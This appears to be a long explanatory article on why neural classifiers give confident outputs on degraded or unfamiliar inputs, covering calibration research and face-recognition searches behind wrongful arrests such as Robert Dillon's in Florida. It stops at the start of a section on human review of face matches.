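# Confident model outputs on unfamiliar or degraded inputs, and the people who act on them

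## How a model gives a confident answer to an input it was not built for

A classifier is a computer program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as healthy or diseased for a retina, or gun or something else for an object in a corridor. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train a network by running it on labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The network usually returns a confidence score with its answer, but this score may not be the probability that the answer is right. Police officers, doctors and school staff read these scores, or alerts that depend on them. The scores do not reliably drop when the input is poor.

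### Degraded, strange and missing inputs

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the inputs used to train and test the model. The term covers several situations in which models fail in different ways.

A degraded input is of a familiar kind but has lost information, like a blurred photograph or a DNA sample of a few cells. One of the model's categories is still the right answer. An input of an unknown kind, such as a picture of a cat given to a program that grades retinal images, has no right answer among the categories. A missing input never reaches the model, because an upload fails or a user forgets the attachment, and the model answers from whatever it did receive, perhaps only the text of the question.

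Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the first two situations separately because nobody can score accuracy on an image that fits no category. For such images, they could only check whether confidence fell. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) also distinguishes unusual inputs from those that hold less information about the answer. A photograph from a new brand of camera may look unusual and still hold everything needed for the answer. A degraded photograph holds less of that information, so a better model can help only up to a point, after which the correct response is lower confidence.

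### The numbers that people read as confidence

For each category a classifier first computes a raw output, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into figures that look like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit for category k, and K is the number of categories. The results are all positive and add up to 1. The system reports the largest as its confidence.

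If two categories have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a share of 7.39/8.39, or 88%, because e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1. If both logits are tripled, to 6 and 0, the first category gets 403.4/404.4, or 99.75%. The ranking and the evidence are the same, but the doubt has fallen from about one in eight to one in four hundred. The model's confidence depends on the size of the logits, which depends on training as well as on what the picture shows. Because the shares must add up to 1, the retina program also has to put the cat in one of its retina categories, unless the developers added a category for "none of these".

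Face recognition systems encode each face as a long list of numbers and compute a similarity score from how close two lists are. This score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, even when the software displays it on a scale from 0 to 100. Two blurred faces can get a high score partly because the blur has removed the details that would tell them apart.

Forensic DNA software reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if a stranger did. Converting this ratio into the odds that the suspect contributed also requires the base rate, discussed below, so a ratio of 1,000 does not by itself mean odds of 1,000 to 1.

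### Why training does not control confidence far from the data

Training minimises a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right category. The loss therefore does not penalise high confidence on a cat or a smear of grey pixels unless the developers included such pictures in the training data.

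Training also pushes a network towards higher confidence on familiar examples. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by making the logits larger. In their experiments, deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes but were more overconfident.

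Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, describe two models that give identical outputs on all the available test data. The models differ only in that one has a large weight on a feature that is zero in every test example, such as a sensor channel that only becomes active in a fault. Their accuracy and confidence scores are therefore the same in testing, but their answers diverge when the fault occurs. The construction proves that such pairs can exist, and Shakhovska and colleagues say it does not show that deployed models typically contain such a feature. But it does show that testing only predictions on familiar data cannot guarantee how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

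How confident, then, does an ordinary network become far from its data? Two results seem to point in opposite directions.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. ReLU units, a very common component, pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, an input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories share exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the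 others keeps growing without limit, as it grew when the logits went from (2, 0) to (6, 0).

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. A pixel cannot be brighter than white, so the theorem does not strictly apply to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But their experiments still found high confidence on unfamiliar images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 0.949 on test photographs of those ten kinds, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. They also scaled up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. For 99.9% of those images, the confidence stayed above 95%.

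In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that across eight datasets, the further the inputs departed from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant, which was roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data.

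Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the inner layers. Training aligns the weights with the patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that overlap less with the weights, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that the network adds at each layer whatever the input is. In a trained network, these add up to something close to the guess the network would make without seeing the input.

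A model's blind guess is the one it would make without any information from the image. If it was trained on ten equally common categories, that guess is 10% for each, and a drift towards it looks like appropriate doubt. But if 95% of a screening program's training images were healthy, the blind guess is a 95% chance of healthy, and a nearly blank image would tend to produce a confident all-clear.

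A classifier keeps answering even when its confidence drops. Kang and colleagues set up a task that gave +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A standard classifier almost never declined, however noisy the images became, because declining was never the correct label in training. They then trained a network to predict the reward of each action instead. With ten categories, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average and declining earns 0. As the images became noisier, this network's predictions drifted towards these averages, so it declined more often.

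One of the exceptions involved a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. When the researchers blurred the photographs, its outputs drifted towards the constant. But when they added impulse noise (scattered specks), its internal signals grew and its outputs moved away from the constant, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

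That exception suggests how the two results fit together. Hein and colleagues studied signals that grow and Kang and colleagues mostly studied signals that fade, so much depends on whether the unfamiliar input contains patterns the network responds to. Blur mostly removes edges and texture, so it is reasonable to expect the network's output to move towards the most common answer, with confidence that falls but may not fall far enough. Noise and strange objects can contain strong patterns of their own, so we can't safely predict whether confidence will rise or fall.

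Changing the training helps with only some unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with added noise images, rewarding it for giving all ten categories equal confidence on them. Average confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100 on noise and from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary photographs of other things, so the retraining worked least well on the unfamiliar inputs that looked most like the ones the network was built for.

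### Calibration, and a correction that stops working

When a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar or degraded inputs, its confidence has to fall as fast for it to stay calibrated. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, compares the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

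$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is measured across a set of cases, so a low value doesn't show that a model is reliable on any one of them. Ovadia and colleagues note that a model that returns the overall frequency of each outcome for every input is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the particular input. ECE also depends on which cases the tester included.

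The standard fix is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on a range of image and text classifiers. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 3, the logits (6, 0) go back to (2, 0) and the confidence drops from 99.75% to 88%. Scaling never changes the top answer. Developers choose the T that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples, which takes a fraction of a second. On a 110-layer network that classifies CIFAR-100 photographs, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

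Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples and the future inputs come from the same source. Without that assumption, there is little reason to rely on the method. Suppose the logits (2, 0) go with a right answer 88% of the time on clear photographs but only 60% of the time on blurred ones. T is the same for both, so the screen still shows 88% for the blurred photographs. A value of T large enough to correct this would make the confidence shown for clear photographs far too low. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, adds that rescaling changes how the probability is spread but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the logits contain no information about the difference.

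Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem in 2019. They compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. In the median corrupted set, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.127 to 0.049. In the worst quarter of the sets, the ECE was at least 0.288 without temperature scaling and at least 0.180 with it. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, did best, with an ECE of at least 0.110 in their worst quarter. Most methods also returned high confidence when a classifier of handwritten digits was given letters.

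Newer networks have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a small classifier uses to assign the picture to a category. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was under 0.04. Accuracy fell to 0.34 under moderately heavy cloud and to 0.15 under the heaviest, where ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across encoders. Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean pictures per dataset, nor an ensemble of five of the small classifiers could counteract the decline. A more elaborate classifier roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

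In that study, motion blur did much less harm than sensor noise (accuracy was 0.66 against 0.15 at the middle strength). This fits the pattern in Kang and colleagues' work, though the strengths of different corruptions are not strictly comparable. The best-calibrated encoders on clean pictures were not the best-calibrated under cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, so a buyer who compares products on clean test data learns almost nothing about which one will be overconfident in bad conditions.

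However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models shift only slightly towards overconfidence on corrupted and difficult pictures, whereas older networks shift a lot. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and tested them on real changes such as a new scanner or patient population. Models built on large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, calibration under these changes also improved when the temperature was fitted on a set that included about a tenth unrelated photographs of textures, though this often made calibration on familiar data worse.

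The findings probably differ partly because each team changed the inputs in a different way. A mammogram from a new scanner still shows the breast, whereas a satellite picture under full cloud may show almost nothing of the ground. That does not explain the results of *Beyond Overconfidence*, which also used synthetic corruptions, and most of the encoders that failed under cloud were themselves large pretrained networks. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) is closer to the pessimistic findings. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, calibration error rose steadily with the severity of the corruption for every method tested, including the new one it proposes. Newer models start out better calibrated, but buyers have to test a particular model on dark or blurred inputs to know whether it stays calibrated on them.

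### From a score to an act

Even a well-calibrated number can mislead a reader who ignores the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows how the two combine:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

In words, the odds after seeing the evidence E equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before.

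An alarm that goes off for 90% of real threats and 1% of harmless events has a likelihood ratio of 90. If one event in ten is a real threat, the odds of a real threat are 1 to 9 before an alarm and 10 to 1 after it, so the alarm is right 91% of the time. If one event in a thousand is a real threat, the odds after an alarm are 90 to 999, and the alarm is right about 8% of the time. If bad lighting then raises the rate of false alarms from 1% to 10%, the likelihood ratio drops to 9 and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, although the message on the screen looks the same in all three cases.

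A softmax probability reflects the base rate in its training data, so a classifier trained on half healthy and half diseased images will overstate the probability of disease in a clinic where disease is rare, even when every image is sharp. A likelihood ratio leaves out the base rate, so the reader has to supply it to get a probability. A similarity score can be read as a probability only after someone has measured how often each score corresponds to a true match in photographs of the same quality.

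Most systems report a match, a finding or an alarm when the score is above a set threshold. Some also allow abstention, where the model gives no answer if the input is unsuitable or its confidence is too low. If the case then goes to a person, this is called deferral. Abstaining more often generally improves accuracy on the remaining cases but leaves fewer automatic answers. However, a rule that abstains only when confidence is low lets confident errors through, and Lehmann and colleagues found that such a rule could not avoid these errors under cloud. Designers can instead add a separate detector that checks the input itself, or have the model return a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers rather than a single one.

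The person who then receives the result may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, names this bias as one cause of over-reliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. The two need separate counts. If a system is right 95% of the time, a person who always agrees with it will also be right 95% of the time, but that record doesn't show whether the person could catch the other 5%.

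An unfamiliar input can lead to a harmful act through a chain of five links: the input, the model's output, how the software or a colleague presented that output, who read it, and what that person did. The nine cases that follow, some of them incidents and some experiments, all trace this chain. A fault at one link does not always reach the next. A blurred photograph does no harm if the software rejects it, and a wrong match does little harm if the investigator treats it as a tip and checks where the suspect was that day. Different parties also control different links. The developer sets the threshold, the vendor or the customer designs the screen, and a police force, hospital or school decides what its staff must check before they act.

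## A 93% face match and the arrest of Robert Dillon

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy in south-west Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon says he had never been to that city. He became a suspect because a face recognition search returned his photograph and a police sergeant passed the result on as a 93% match. Prosecutors dropped the case that October.

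Dillon, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is now suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, the sheriff of Jacksonville and two officers. The fullest account of the case is the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, First Amended Complaint* (July 2026), which presents one side's allegations. Several are made "upon information and belief", meaning that the lawyers think them true but cannot yet prove them. News outlets had reported no ruling on the allegations by early December 2026. Press coverage also contains basic errors. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) gives his first name as Richard and wrongly dates the arrest to 2023, the year of the restaurant incident.

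### From a photographed screen to an arrest

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a girl under twelve told a police officer at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach that a man had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. The next morning a second officer watched the surveillance footage and attached two phone photographs to his report. The ACLU believes that he took them of the computer screen, and that these photographs, rather than an export of the video file, were later used in the face search. They show the man at low resolution, with his face turned and partly in shadow. Photographing a screen also adds glare and shifts the colours.

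The restaurant's manager told Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell looked through booking photographs and the county's sex offender register but found no suspect, so in late November he sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, had a search run and replied by email on 15 December. O'Connell's notes describe the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU quotes the notes but not the email, so it is unclear who first used the word "match" or exactly what the software displayed. The ACLU alleges that Walters did not warn O'Connell that the result was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored or how poor the pictures were.

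It is also unclear which program produced the figure. The original June version of the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, Complaint* (2026) named FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across the state. The July version drops that sheriff as a defendant and states only that the Jacksonville office has access to several systems, including FACES. Florida police do use other systems; investigators in Gainesville search both FACES and the private company Clearview AI's database, according to The Alligator (2026), a student newspaper.

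O'Connell phoned Dillon on the afternoon the email arrived. Dillon told him that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, O'Connell answered that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced. The ACLU alleges that O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file.

On 10 January 2024 an officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later an analyst searched automatic licence plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles, covering the day of the incident and the days on either side. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle. The file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July, when O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

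The application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice. According to the ACLU, it left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, his scar, the distance to his home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It also implied that the manager had seen what happened, although she had told O'Connell that she was busy and had not seen or heard everything the man did.

These omissions differ in weight. A missing plate record is only moderate evidence that Dillon wasn't there, because plate readers do not cover every road and people travel in other people's cars. If the readers would have caught a real visitor's car seven times in ten, a blank result would cut the odds that he was there to about a third of their previous value. The scar might not have shown in a shadowed photograph of a screen, but it might have shown in the original video. The manager's remark seems the most damaging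 to the case against Dillon, because someone who lives 300 miles away is very unlikely to be a restaurant's regular customer. O'Connell had known about the remark since November, and checking it against Dillon's address would have taken almost no effort.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in custody and got out the next day by borrowing $1,500 and pledging the title to his truck. He could not work for about a month. The state attorney dropped all charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, which does not fit its own dates.) Removing the arrest from his record took nearly a year.

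The agencies blame one another. Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision to go ahead with a warrant belongs solely to the State Attorney's Office. That answer is weak if the allegations are true, since prosecutors and the judge could weigh only what was in the application. Both Jacksonville agencies later declined to discuss the lawsuit, Raphael Louis Hipos and Yi-Jin Yu of ABC News report in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026). The article also quotes the Pinellas sheriff's office, then still a defendant, as saying that face search results "are never 'matches'" and that any blame lies with the officer who treated one as grounds for arrest.

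### Why a face search always finds someone

A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a database of known faces, called the gallery. The software locates the face in the probe image, and the software or an operator may resize or enhance it. A neural network then encodes the face as a list of numbers, called a template. The software compares this template with the stored template for each gallery photograph, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a candidate list.

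If s is the similarity score, p the probe image and g₁ to g_N the gallery photographs, the top entry on the list is

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} s(p, g_i)$$

The formula doesn't account for whether the culprit is in the gallery. If he has never had a Florida driving licence or a mugshot, and so isn't in it, the search still gives someone else the highest score.

That somebody will usually look a lot like him, and the resemblance gets closer as the gallery grows. Suppose the scores between a probe image and strangers' faces follow a bell curve. In a gallery of 1,000 strangers, the best score will typically be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their average). FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU. In a gallery that size, the best stranger's score will be about 5.4 standard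 deviations above the average. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but the top score still rises with the size of the gallery, so a high score can come from the number of faces searched.

A threshold can remove weak candidates, but one that sounds strict may still be too loose for a gallery of this size. If a threshold allows one false match per million comparisons, a search of 49 million photographs yields about 49 false matches, and a search of FACES would yield 38 or 39. The table shows how results for the larger gallery change as the threshold rises. The last column assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true.

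| False matches allowed | Expected false matches among 49 million images | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.49 | 39% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.049 | 5% |

Suppose the culprit is in the gallery in 70% of cases, and the search then finds him 90% of the time. On average, a list will contain 0.63 right answers. At the loosest threshold in the table, it will also contain 49 wrong ones, so a candidate picked from it at random has a 1.3% chance of being the culprit. Candidates near the top have better odds, and if the probe image is sharp, the first may have much better odds. But an officer can't work out how much better from a figure of 93% alone. The officer would also need to know how many faces the program searched and how the second and third candidates scored, since first place means little if the runner-up got 92%.

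Investigators who want a lead often prefer a fixed-length list of candidates with no minimum match score, because they reason that a poor candidate wastes only the time it takes to check. This is sensible if someone actually checks the candidates.

### What a poor photograph does to the ranking

The bell-curve example also shows why the quality of the probe image matters more in a large gallery. Suppose the culprit's photograph is in the gallery of 38.5 million and, with a clear probe image, scores 8 standard deviations above the strangers' average. He easily comes first, since the best stranger scores about 5.4. If blur lowers his score to 4.5, about 130 strangers will outscore him, whereas in a gallery of 1,000 he would still come first.

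Blur may also change the strangers' scores, so its real effect has to be measured in experiments. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, searched galleries of good photographs with probe images that they had blurred or reduced in resolution. Both changes significantly raised the rate of false identifications. Under these conditions, the gap in accuracy between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and white people. The researchers warned that accuracy could collapse when police compare surveillance pictures with official portraits, as probably happened in Walters's search.

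The public record doesn't show that FACES has any automatic protection against this. Its training materials say that poor light, low resolution and a turned head make results less reliable, but according to the ACLU they set no numeric limit on image quality and leave the judgment to the user. The ACLU alleges that Walters did not assess the pictures before the search. A quality gate, which rejects unsuitable inputs before the main model answers, would have dealt with the problem at the first step, perhaps by sending O'Connell back to the restaurant for the video file. It would also have rejected some poor pictures that would have led to the right person.

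The other problem is that the culprit may not be in the gallery. Developers have mostly tried to detect this by setting a threshold on the top score, which works badly for the reasons above. In 2025, researchers proposed a different test that relies on many people having several photographs in a gallery. If the top candidate is the person in the probe image, his other photographs should also rank near the top. If he is a lookalike who resembles the culprit in one picture, his others should be scattered further down. The researchers trained a classifier on those ranks and tested it with two sets of photographs and four face recognition programs. It could tell the two situations apart on sharp probe images and also on blurred and low-resolution ones, though apparently only with programs trained by newer methods.

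Unlike a similarity score, a test like this would give police an estimate of whether the search could have succeeded at all. It wouldn't work for someone with only one licence photograph in the gallery, because there would be no other pictures to rank. A close lookalike's other photographs may also rank fairly high, because they show a similar face too. The experiments show that the idea can work on research datasets, but a police force would still have to measure the test's error rate on its own gallery. An officer could also over-trust a reassuring result as easily as a high similarity score.

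### Why the photo array did not check the match

O'Connell did look for confirmation by arranging a photo array, in which a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, that is normally further evidence of guilt, because an innocent suspect has no particular reason to resemble the culprit.

A face search removes that safeguard. It selects a person from millions because he resembles the culprit, and police then choose fillers who resemble that person. Even if he is innocent, he is likely to look more like the face the witness remembers than any of the five fillers do. The ACLU argues that the manager's choice therefore repeated the program's error.

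Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time when his picture is in the array. If police had found an innocent man through his car or a tip, she might pick him 10% of the time. Her choice would then be 8 times more probable if the suspect were guilty than if he were innocent, a likelihood ratio of 8. If police had found the innocent man by searching for the culprit's face, she might pick him 60% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3. For a suspect who starts with a 2% chance of being the culprit, the first ratio raises the chance to 14% and the second to about 2.6%. With any realistic percentages, the better the program is at finding lookalikes, the less a witness's agreement adds to the evidence against a suspect.

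The array in Jacksonville Beach had other faults. It took place more than two months after the incident. The officer showed the photographs one at a time and then all six together, which let the manager compare them with each other rather than with her memory. The warrant application still called the procedure "sequential". Nobody showed the girl any photographs. She had seen the man close up, so her memory may have been better than the manager's, but an array built around the same face would have had the same flaw.

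The warrant application said the manager had chosen the same man Walters had identified by face recognition. To a judge, that would look like two pieces of evidence. The manager's certainty would have made it even more persuasive, especially as she had reportedly seen the real customer several times.

This sequence is common among publicly known wrongful arrests that followed mistaken face searches. The ACLU counts fifteen such arrests in the United States, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from an array. The count doesn't show how often witnesses pick the wrong person after a face search, because it leaves out cases where the search was right and cases involving innocent people that never became public.

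### The search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams

Detroit police had made a similar mistake four years earlier. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft from a boutique. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that they kept him overnight before showing him pictures from the shop's surveillance footage, and that he told them he was not the man in the pictures. He spent about thirty hours in custody. As in Dillon's case, the photo array followed a face search. The witness who picked Williams from the array had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the surveillance video.

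The search reportedly produced two lists of 243 candidates each. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one and did not appear on the other. If so, the program rated eight candidates as more similar to the thief than Williams, and a person must have passed over them to choose him. A detective who saw both lists in full would have had good reason to treat the name as a guess.

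By the time a name reaches an investigator, that context has often gone. Jacksonville had already seen this in 2015, when detectives ran a poor photograph through FACES while looking for a man who had sold fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. The program gave Willie Lynch a low score, but an analyst sent his photograph and criminal record to the officers as the likely culprit. The analyst testified at the trial that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives later conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch has maintained that the match was false. (The ACLU, which recounts the case, describes the offence as a purchase in the Dillon complaint.) 

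The Lynch case suggests that a low score does not protect people if it never reaches the investigator. In Dillon's case, the investigator received the score but not the rest of the candidate list. Sending the whole list with the scores and the probe image would be an easy fix, since all three already exist. Whether officers would interpret the list sensibly depends on how well people compare unfamiliar faces.

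### The police case for face search

Face recognition is very accurate on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, reported in 2018 that the best one failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs. Algorithms have improved since. These results come mostly from mugshots and similar portraits, in which people face the camera in decent light. They are strong evidence that police can identify someone in custody who gives a false name, but weaker evidence that police can identify a man in a dark corner of a restaurant.

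Police also need leads. O'Connell was investigating a crime against a child, with no name and no result from the booking photographs. In a case like that, a face search can produce a short list of possible suspects within minutes, and an innocent person on the list comes to no harm if officers rule him out by checking where he was. Without the software, they would rely more on tips and eyewitnesses, which have also led to wrongful arrests.

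Comparing known wrongful arrests with the number of searches makes face recognition look more reliable than it is. Fifteen such arrests are known nationwide, while FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida. But most searches do not lead to an arrest, so the errors should be compared with a much smaller number. The count of wrongful arrests may also be too low. Dillon's case became public because prosecutors dropped it and he sued, but a person who pleaded guilty to a minor offence might never learn that a search had been involved. The ACLU of Florida also believes that the Pinellas sheriff does not audit the system's accuracy. If that is right, nobody knows how often it leads police to the wrong person.

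The Pinellas sheriff's office told Hipos and Yu that its safeguards were adequate, because its training makes "unequivocally clear" that the system is only an investigative tool and that officers must independently establish probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest. On this view, the technology worked as intended and a police officer misused it. The argument depends on whether telling officers that a match is only a lead changes what they do.

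### Rules that call a match a lead

Jacksonville Beach had such a rule from April 2022. A written order described FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity, not solely on the search. The rule did not prevent Dillon's arrest, and O'Connell may not have thought he was breaking it. He had phoned the suspect, requested a plate search and got an identification from a witness. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably treat a photo array as the agency's own determination, because the order did not explain what counts as independent evidence. The order also did not address the quality of the probe image or what officers must tell a judge. It covered only FACES, so it did not apply if Walters used another program.

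Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said publicly that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. The ACLU alleges that his own staff did something close to that in another case. In March 2026, police arrested Jalil Richardson for car theft after the sheriff's office reported an "85% match". The only other step police had taken was a photo array. Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job and his home before prosecutors dropped the charges. Waters's remark rules out arrests based on a match alone, but officers in both cases had, at least nominally, relied on more than that.

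Detroit and Indiana have closed that gap by forbidding arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo array. Detroit accepted its rule in 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit, and also agreed not to put a person into an array based on a face search alone. The second restriction applies earlier, before a witness can come to remember the wrong face as the culprit's.

Under either restriction, O'Connell would have needed more evidence to arrest Dillon, and nothing in the complaint suggests that he had it. Some correct matches will not lead to an arrest under these restrictions, because police find no other evidence. How many depends on how hard police can be expected to look. Footage from the restaurant showed that the man had not ordered at the counter, so the ACLU believes he ordered online or through the McDonald's app. An account there would have held a payment method, a phone number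 or an email address. Older footage might have shown the regular customer's face more clearly. The ACLU believes police never asked for the account records or reviewed the older footage.

Those records would have been useful because they do not depend on what the culprit looks like, so if the match was wrong, they would probably have pointed to someone else. That test defines independent evidence better than any list of approved steps, and it rules out some of what police commonly gather. Officers in Gainesville follow up a lead by finding out where the person lives and whether he has had run-ins with the police, according to The Alligator. An address can contradict a match, as it should have for Dillon, but a criminal record mostly cannot, particularly when a large share of the gallery is mugshots, because lookalikes found among the mugshots will have records too.

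Other rules regulate the software instead. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet permits only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, leaving each department to fill in the percentage. This would exclude bad products, but an officer could still run a bad photograph through a good one. At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of face recognition outright, which prevents these arrests but also loses all the correct leads.

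Courts have begun to add limits too. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied qualified immunity at this stage to the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police. That doctrine protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that the law was not clear.

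Florence also had a policy that treated matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued* (the newsletter Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search returned two different men, Osorio from an old booking photograph and another man from a Facebook profile, and that the suit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. If this is accurate, the detective knew that at least one of the program's matches was wrong.

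The ruling gives police a stronger reason to check matches than an internal order does, because an officer who ignores it may have to pay damages. But it lets the case continue without deciding whether Osorio's allegations are true, and a federal trial court in Kentucky does not bind one in Florida. Its wording also covers a match with no corroboration, whereas O'Connell had the manager's identification. Dillon's lawyers would have to persuade their court that an identification from an array built around the match does not corroborate it. Another part of the decision may help them more. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio, and the ACLU makes much the same complaint about what O'Connell left out.

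## Do people catch a false face match?

Police rules that call a face match a lead rely on someone checking it. The check includes ordinary detective work, such as finding out where the suspect was, and a visual review, in which someone decides whether any face on the candidate list belongs to the person in the probe image. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police chiefs in large North American cities, considers this review "arguably the most important" step of a face search. In experiments, people do the visual review badly, particularly when the photograph is poor or the software has already given an answer.

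### Comparing strangers' faces

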